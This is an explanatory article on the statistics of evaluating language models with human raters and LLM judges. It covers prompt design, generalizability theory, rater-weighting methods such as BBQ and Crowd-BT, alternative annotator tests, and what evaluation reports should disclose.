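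A developer who wants inventive prompts probably shouldn't ask raters how inventive their own prompts are. Skurnik and Kenett had people propose solutions to everyday dilemmas and rate their own ideas. These ratings often differed from those of a language model trained on expert judgements. The model is an imperfect standard, but earlier studies also found that people struggle to judge their own creative work.

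To test the conjecture directly, researchers could have the same people write prompts and judge a common set of answers with known faults. Other people would score the prompts without knowing who wrote them, and the researchers would record how long each participant spent on both tasks to help separate talent from effort. The study would need about 85 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3. With the 20 or so workers who supplied most of the data for Bai and colleagues, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

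### Fixed prompts or free choice

A developer can avoid depending on raters' creativity by giving everyone the same prompts. Every model then gets the same questions, several people can judge each item, and the developer can measure how often they agree and hide golden questions among the items. If raters choose their own prompts, a model tested in March may get easier questions than one tested in June. Bai and colleagues, who discouraged repetition, suspected that experienced workers drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

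A small fixed set of prompts also makes the comparison less precise, which is a less obvious problem. Suppose two models are equal on average, but the win rate varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows the 95% margin of error when 1,000 votes are used to estimate how the models compare on prompts of this kind in general.

| Prompts | Votes on each | Margin of error |
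|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | ±9 points |
| 200 | 5 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | ±3 points |

A calculation that treats all the votes as independent gives ±3 points in every case, which is badly wrong for the set of 20. That result depends on which 20 prompts the developer picked, even if fifty people judged each one carefully. Letting raters choose their own prompts usually brings in many more, though the gain is smaller if a few people write most of them or everyone asks similar things.

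Free choice of what to write may also help raters judge. Smith and colleagues compared voting during a conversation with two other methods. In one, raters read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker. In the other, raters scored a single model after chatting with it, and the researchers calculated how often one model would score higher than another. The table shows how often the researchers' expected winner won on the question of which model people would prefer to talk to.

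| Main difference between the models | Choosing replies while chatting | Comparing finished conversations | Scoring one model after a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | 74% | 77% | 58% |
| Size of the model | 49% | 56% | 60% |
| Training on conversations | 93% | 70% | 71% |

No method was best for all three. A model without training on conversations often gave replies that made little sense in context, and Smith and colleagues suspect that this was more obvious to the person chatting than to someone reading later. The 93% exaggerates the advantage because it credits each conversation to the model that won more of its turns. The share of individual turns won was 82%, still well above 70%.

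Developers can combine the two approaches by collecting prompts from many people, limiting how many each person contributes, and giving a fixed sample to all raters. With 200 prompts and five votes on each, the margin of error in the example is only one point wider than with 1,000 separate prompts, and the developer can still measure agreement. Raters would lose the advantage of judging answers to their own questions, so each prompt's author could add a note on what they wanted.

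The same design could measure how much prompt writers differ. If 50 people each wrote 20 prompts for the same two models, and other raters judged the answers, the developer could compare win rates across writers. With one vote per prompt, chance alone would give those win rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A clearly wider spread would be evidence that the result depends on who writes the prompts.

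## Measuring rater differences and correcting for them

A developer who wants a more reliable result can add prompts, add raters, or give some raters' votes more weight. Which of these helps most depends on why the scores differ.

### Splitting the variance

Researchers use generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to estimate how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from each source. This table gives invented variances for a study in which several raters each score every model's answer to every prompt.

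| Source of variation | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models are better than others | 1 |
| Model by rater | Raters favour different models | 0.5 |
| Model by prompt | Models do well on different prompts | 1 |
| Remainder | Everything else, including lapses of attention | 6 |

Raters also differ in strictness, and some prompts are harder than others. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, separates errors that change the order of the scores from errors that raise or lower them all. A strict rater who scores every model lowers all their scores but doesn't change which model comes first. The lower scores still matter if a developer wants to know whether a model averages above 4 out of 5.

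For a ranking, the formula that Stanford AIMS Lab gives is

reliability = model variance / (model variance + error)

error = (model by rater) / raters + (model by prompt) / prompts + remainder / (raters × prompts)

With five raters and 100 prompts, the error is 0.5/5 + 1/100 + 6/500, or 0.122, and the reliability is 1/1.122, or 0.89.

| Raters | Prompts | Scores per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
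| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 31 | 496 | 0.93 |

Doubling the number of prompts barely improves reliability, because most of the error comes from having only five raters. Even with unlimited prompts, reliability with those five raters could not exceed 0.91. Sadab and Sakhawat faced the same kind of limit with three raters in their emoji test. The remainder is by far the largest variance, but it adds little error because the formula divides it by all 500 scores.

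The last row is the most useful for a developer with a fixed budget. Sixteen raters who each score 31 prompts produce about as many scores as five raters who each score 100, but their ranking is more reliable. This advantage is smaller if each new rater needs expensive training.

These reliability figures also depend on which models are in the test. Among a few leading models of similar quality, the model variance might be 0.1 instead of 1. With everything else unchanged, five raters and 100 prompts would then give a reliability of only 0.45. A test can therefore separate strong models from weak ones very well and still be unable to rank the top three.

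To estimate the variances, a developer needs several people to rate the same answers. If each rater has a separate set of prompts, as on an open voting site where visitors write their own, the developer can't tell whether a model did badly because of the rater or the prompts. The developer also has to decide whether the raters are a sample from a larger group. Five crowdworkers usually are, so the differences between them count as error. But a company choosing an assistant for five particular managers wants to measure their differences in taste.

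A ranking can be highly reliable and still be wrong. If every rater favours long answers, models that write longer answers will score higher with every rater and on every prompt. The formula counts that advantage as model variance, so the shared bias can make the test look more reliable.

### How many raters a test needs

The formula assumes that a rater's leaning towards a model persists from prompt to prompt. Many sample size calculations ignore this and treat each item's ratings as if they came from new people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the difference this makes.

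Pandita and colleagues used existing datasets in which many people had labelled the same texts. In one of these, DICES, 123 people judged whether each of 350 conversations with a chatbot was safe. The researchers drew random samples of these labels to represent a human standard and two models, A and B. They left model A's sample unchanged but replaced some of model B's labels with random ones, 30% in the main results. A good test should show that A is closer to the human standard, and they looked for the smallest number of ratings that made the difference statistically significant.

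They drew the samples in three ways:

| What the researchers drew | What happens to a rater's habits |
|---|---|
| Items, then one set of raters for all of them | They affect every item |
| Items, then a new set of raters for each item | They mostly average out across items |
| Batches of items, then items and raters within each batch | They affect every item in the batch |

Suppose one of ten raters calls every conversation unsafe. A researcher picks five raters at random, allowing repeats, and uses the same five for 100 conversations. The harsh rater is missing from the sample 59% of the time and otherwise supplies at least a fifth of the labels. If the researcher instead picks five raters again for each conversation, the harsh rater supplies close to 10% of the labels every time. Picking again for each conversation therefore makes the results look much steadier than they would be if a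 developer hired five people to rate all 100.

One measure used on DICES was the average gap between the spread of a model's labels and the spread of human labels. For this measure, 1,000 ratings were enough whether the researchers drew new raters for each conversation or kept the same raters throughout, but the best way to divide the ratings changed. The clearest result came from 40 raters on each of 25 conversations when the raters were new each time, and from 100 raters on each of 10 conversations when they stayed the same.

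The third method suits a dataset of social media comments in which each batch of 20 comments was rated by the same people. Keeping each batch's raters together raised the best number of raters per comment from 9 to 20 and the total number of ratings from 500 to 1,000.

These numbers of raters gave the clearest results of those Pandita and colleagues tried, the largest of which was 100, but they are not minimums. The best number did not rise when the researchers scored models by how often they matched the majority label. On DICES, 40 raters remained best, although the evidence became weaker. On the social media comments, one rater per comment remained best, but the test needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

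The exact figures don't apply to preference tests, because these raters labelled single texts and model B's faults were artificial. Detecting a smaller difference between the models also takes more data. When random labels replaced only 20% of model B's labels, a test on DICES that kept the same raters throughout needed 2,500 ratings. The general result should still apply, because it has the same cause as the design effect, which reduces the value of many votes from one person. A developer can repeat the analysis on its own votes only if it gives each rater a code that stays the same across items, and Pandita and colleagues found that public datasets often lack these codes.

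### Giving careful raters more weight

Hiring more people is expensive, so some methods try to get more out of the votes a developer already has. The ranking method by Aczel and colleagues, called BBQ, estimates each rater's q (the share of informed votes) without needing any known answers. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with a provisional score for each model and a provisional q for each rater.
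2. For each vote, calculate the probability that it was informed.
3. Set each rater's new q to roughly the average of those probabilities.
4. Recalculate the models' scores, counting each vote in proportion to its probability of being informed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no score moves by more than one Elo point.

The probability in step 2 is

P(informed) = q × p / (q × p + (1 − q) / 2)

where p is the probability, according to the current scores, that an informed rater would make that choice. Suppose a rater's q is 0.8 and the scores give model X a 90% chance of beating Y. A vote for X has an 88% probability of being informed, while a vote for Y has a 44% probability. The vote for Y therefore counts about half as much.

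A rater's q could vary widely when they have cast few votes. BBQ limits this by treating each rater as if they had already cast ten votes, nine of them informed. A rater with 40 real votes, each with an average probability of 0.6 of being informed, would get a new q of (24 + 9) / 50, or 0.66.

The method can't assess a rater from votes on equally good models, because p is 0.5 whichever model the rater chooses and the formula returns the q it started with. Someone who guesses on every item would keep a q of about 0.9. Finding careless raters this way therefore requires some comparisons with a clear winner, even if the developer only cares about two closely matched models.

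Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ by drawing new samples of raters thousands of times and checking how often the expected winner came first. They compared BBQ with a Bradley-Terry model that ignores rater quality and with Crowd-BT, an older method that estimates it. HUMAINE is a set of votes on language models from the recruitment company Prolific, and MT-Bench is the six-model test described earlier.

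| Votes | Ignoring rater quality | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Screened image raters | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened image raters | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All image raters | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

BBQ helped most where rater quality varied most. Among the unscreened image raters, it recovered about half of what was lost by not screening, so it was a poor substitute for choosing good raters. But it let the researchers keep the unscreened votes in the combined data and still identify the right winner.

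On language models the gain was about one percentage point at most. MT-Bench was already at 100%, which left no room for improvement. Its expected winner came from the same votes, so the 100% is evidence that the result was stable, not that it was right. The rest of the ranking hardly changed anywhere. For unscreened raters, the correlation with the reference ranking rose from 0.837 to 0.843, but for screened raters BBQ had the lowest correlation of the three methods by a small margin.

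The results also depend on BBQ's starting assumptions about raters. When Aczel and colleagues set it to assume that nearly all votes were informed, its success rate on all the image raters fell to 80%. An independent test would be useful, especially on chatbot votes, because Aczel and Theis worked for a company that sells rater evaluation.

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues proposed in 2013, uses nearly the same idea. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, describe it as assuming that unreliable raters reverse their verdicts, whereas BBQ assumes that they guess. For most raters the two assumptions are equivalent. Reversing 15% of votes has the same effect on a win rate as guessing on 30%, since half of all guesses match the informed verdict. But if a rater is nearly always wrong, Crowd-BT can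 count their votes as evidence for the other model, while BBQ can only ignore them.

BBQ and Crowd-BT differ more in how they calculate their answers. Each round of BBQ's calculation fits the votes at least as well as the last, so it converges. Crowd-BT has no such guarantee, and it failed to converge when there were only one or two raters. On HUMAINE, Crowd-BT took about 15 minutes and BBQ took a few seconds. But Aczel and colleagues used a simplified version of Crowd-BT from Google, so the original might have done better than the results in the table.

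Xu and colleagues designed their method for LLM judges. It uses the same kind of curve that describes raters who skim, with a separate sensitivity for each judge. In their simulations, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as comparisons accumulated, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. Intervals that allowed for differences between judges remained accurate.

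### When two raters are right and eight are wrong

Because these methods score raters by how well their votes fit the overall ranking, they can fail badly if most raters overlook the same things.

Suppose ten raters each compare models X and Y on 40 prompts. Y writes more fluently but invents references. Eight raters don't notice and choose Y 80% of the time. The other two look up the references and choose X 90% of the time. If every vote counts equally, Y wins 66% of the comparisons.

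With the paper's settings, BBQ would give the eight raters who didn't check the references a q of about 0.92 and the two who did about 0.37. Y's estimated win rate would rise to about 78%. If all ten raters had checked, Y's win rate would have been only 10%. The correction would therefore move the result further from the truth and mark the two best raters as unreliable.

Aczel and colleagues report that raters with a higher q agreed more with the final ranking, with a correlation of 0.55 among screened raters and 0.72 among unscreened ones. They take this as a sign that the method finds good raters. But BBQ calculates q from how well a rater's votes fit the scores, so some correlation is inevitable and would also appear in the example above.

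*STABLEVAL* (2026) reports that when up to 40% of simulated annotators were adversarial, majority votes became much less accurate. Dawid–Skene, an older method that estimates each annotator's error rates, had the smallest errors. Most of the simulated annotators were still honest, so agreement with the others was a sign of accuracy. The simulation does not show what happens when most annotators miss the same fault.

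Before reducing anyone's weight, a developer can look for a skilled minority by checking how often low-scoring raters agree with one another. Two raters who guess will agree on about 50% of items. If the two who checked references each choose X 90% of the time, independently on each item, they will agree on 82%. Low-scoring raters who agree much more than half the time are therefore not guessing. They may have noticed something the majority missed, or they may share a bias, such as always choosing the shorter answer. Reading a few of the items on which they disagreed with the majority should show which.

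Golden questions, which have known answers, help more than agreement between raters. If some of them include planted faults that are hard to spot, the developer can use them to calculate each rater's weight. The two raters who look up references would then get the highest weights.

Removing a rater is a cruder form of weighting. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critique of how researchers combine labels, argues that relying on agreement statistics encourages it. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* excluded one of its six raters, whose agreement with the other five was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among those five. In any group someone will agree least with the rest, and a gap this size does not show that the person was careless.

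The researchers reported the exclusion and checked part of its effect. When both the judge and the human had picked a winner, the same LLM judge came first with five raters and with six, but the middle of the ranking changed. The exclusion therefore matters for choosing between the third and fourth judges, but not for finding the best one.

### Testing whether a language model can replace a rater

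Some developers avoid differences between human raters by having an LLM judge do most of the rating. They first need evidence that its verdicts are good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. It sets one person aside and calculates how well that person's answers match the others', then does the same for the language model. The model beats that person if it matches the others better, or falls short by no more than a set margin. It gets this margin because its labels are cheap, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 10 percentage points against crowdworkers and 20 against experts. The test repeats the comparison for each person, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

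On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed. None passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared two chatbots. GPT-4o failed there even though it matched the experts' majority verdict on 68% of items, slightly more often than the experts matched one another (66%). The sample had only 120 items, with about two experts on each, so the failure may reflect a lack of data more than poor judgment.

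*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea for datasets in which different people rate different items, as in most preference data. The test takes three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much alpha changes. The model passes if it is statistically clear that disagreement has risen by no more than 10%.

In the main set-up, 18 current and recent models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best instructions for each combination, they passed in 47%. Passing depended more on the task than on the model. On MultiPref, three human verdicts had an alpha of 0.28. Replacing one of them with a verdict from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while replacing it with one from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered alpha to 0.24.

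Passing the test means little when the human raters hardly agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random could pass once the raters' alpha fell below 0.1, and they advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. Several of their preference datasets, on images, video and speech, were below 0.2. Calderon and colleagues also warn that researchers could misuse the test by choosing weak raters to make a model look good by comparison.

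A model can also pass overall but fail for some groups of raters. Four models passed on DICES when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. When they repeated the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed with Latinx raters.

### Why matching the average is not the same as being right

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants help people stay in control of their own decisions, for example by asking questions when a request is unclear. OpenAI's o3 scored the assistants' answers. As a check, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 of the answers, about five per answer.

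The alpha between o3's scores and the average human score was 0.58, compared with only 0.32 between each crowdworker's scores and the average of the others. The researchers see this as support for using o3, and it is good evidence that o3 predicts the crowd's average better than one more crowdworker would.

It is much weaker evidence that o3 is right. Suppose an answer contains a false claim and deserves 4 out of 10. Five crowdworkers overlook the claim and give the answer 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, an average of 8. A model that also overlooks it and gives 8 matches the average, while most of the crowdworkers miss it by a point or two. A sixth person who spots the claim gives the correct score of 4 but is the furthest from the average.

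A model that shares the crowd's mistakes, without the random variation between people, will therefore look better than every human. Calderon and colleagues prove a version of this for their own test. When raters choose between categories, a judge that always gives the majority verdict does best, whether or not the majority is correct. In the example with the invented references, that judge would side with the eight raters who missed them. This is a practical concern because Jha found that LLM judges sided with crowdworkers more than with experts.

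Omar and colleagues had one dataset with known answers, a set of small photographs that people had sorted into categories. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But the average person was right about 94% of the time, so agreeing with people was almost the same as being right. Omar and colleagues say their test can't detect errors that the model shares with its human raters.

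Sturgeon and colleagues do not treat crowdworkers as a source of truth either. When they examined disagreements between o3 and the crowd, they tended to side with o3, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. If so, part of the gap between 0.58 and perfect agreement comes from the workers' mistakes rather than o3's. They recommend using specialists, such as teachers to judge whether an assistant encourages learning. The specialists would also need to check some answers on which o3 and the crowd agreed, to catch shared mistakes.

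An LLM judge is a reasonable substitute for human raters when a developer wants to know what a typical crowd would say and has recently checked the judge against one. To find out whether an answer is correct, the developer still needs a person or tool that can check it.

### What a test report should disclose

Readers can't judge most of these problems from a win rate and a confidence interval. The table lists what they would need.

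| What to disclose | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Who the raters were, how the developer recruited, trained and paid them, and what AI help they had | Judge whether they could spot the faults that matter |
| The number of raters and the share of votes from the busiest ones | See whether a few people decided the result |
| Who wrote the prompts, and how many there were | Judge which uses the result applies to |
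| Agreement between raters, and how the calculation handles ties | Compare it with similar tests |
| Results on golden questions and repeated items | Estimate how many votes were careless |
| Each rule for removing or weighting raters, when the developer chose it, and the ranking without it | See whether the correction changed the winner |
| For an LLM judge, its version and instructions, and the people the developer compared it with | Judge whether the comparison was a fair one |
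| Who paid for the test, and whether they sell one of the models or the rating service | Allow for a possible interest in the result |

A developer who has already seen the ranking can choose, even unintentionally, a removal rule that favours its own model. Writing the rule down before the votes come in prevents this.

The most useful thing a developer can publish is the list of votes, with an anonymous code for each rater and each prompt. Calderon and colleagues urge researchers to release the human verdicts behind any comparison with an LLM judge. With the codes, readers can calculate agreement between raters, look for a dissenting minority, try other weights and recompute the confidence interval. If prompts from real users contain private details, the developer can withhold the text and still release the codes and votes.

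A short summary can include most of what matters. Suppose 60 crowdworkers cast 50 votes each, and model X wins 56% of the 3,000 votes. If votes from the same person have an intraclass correlation of 0.02, the margin of error is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8 under the usual formula. The developer could report the 56% with the wider margin, say that it removed four other raters for failing golden questions under a rule set in advance, and give X's win rate with those four included.
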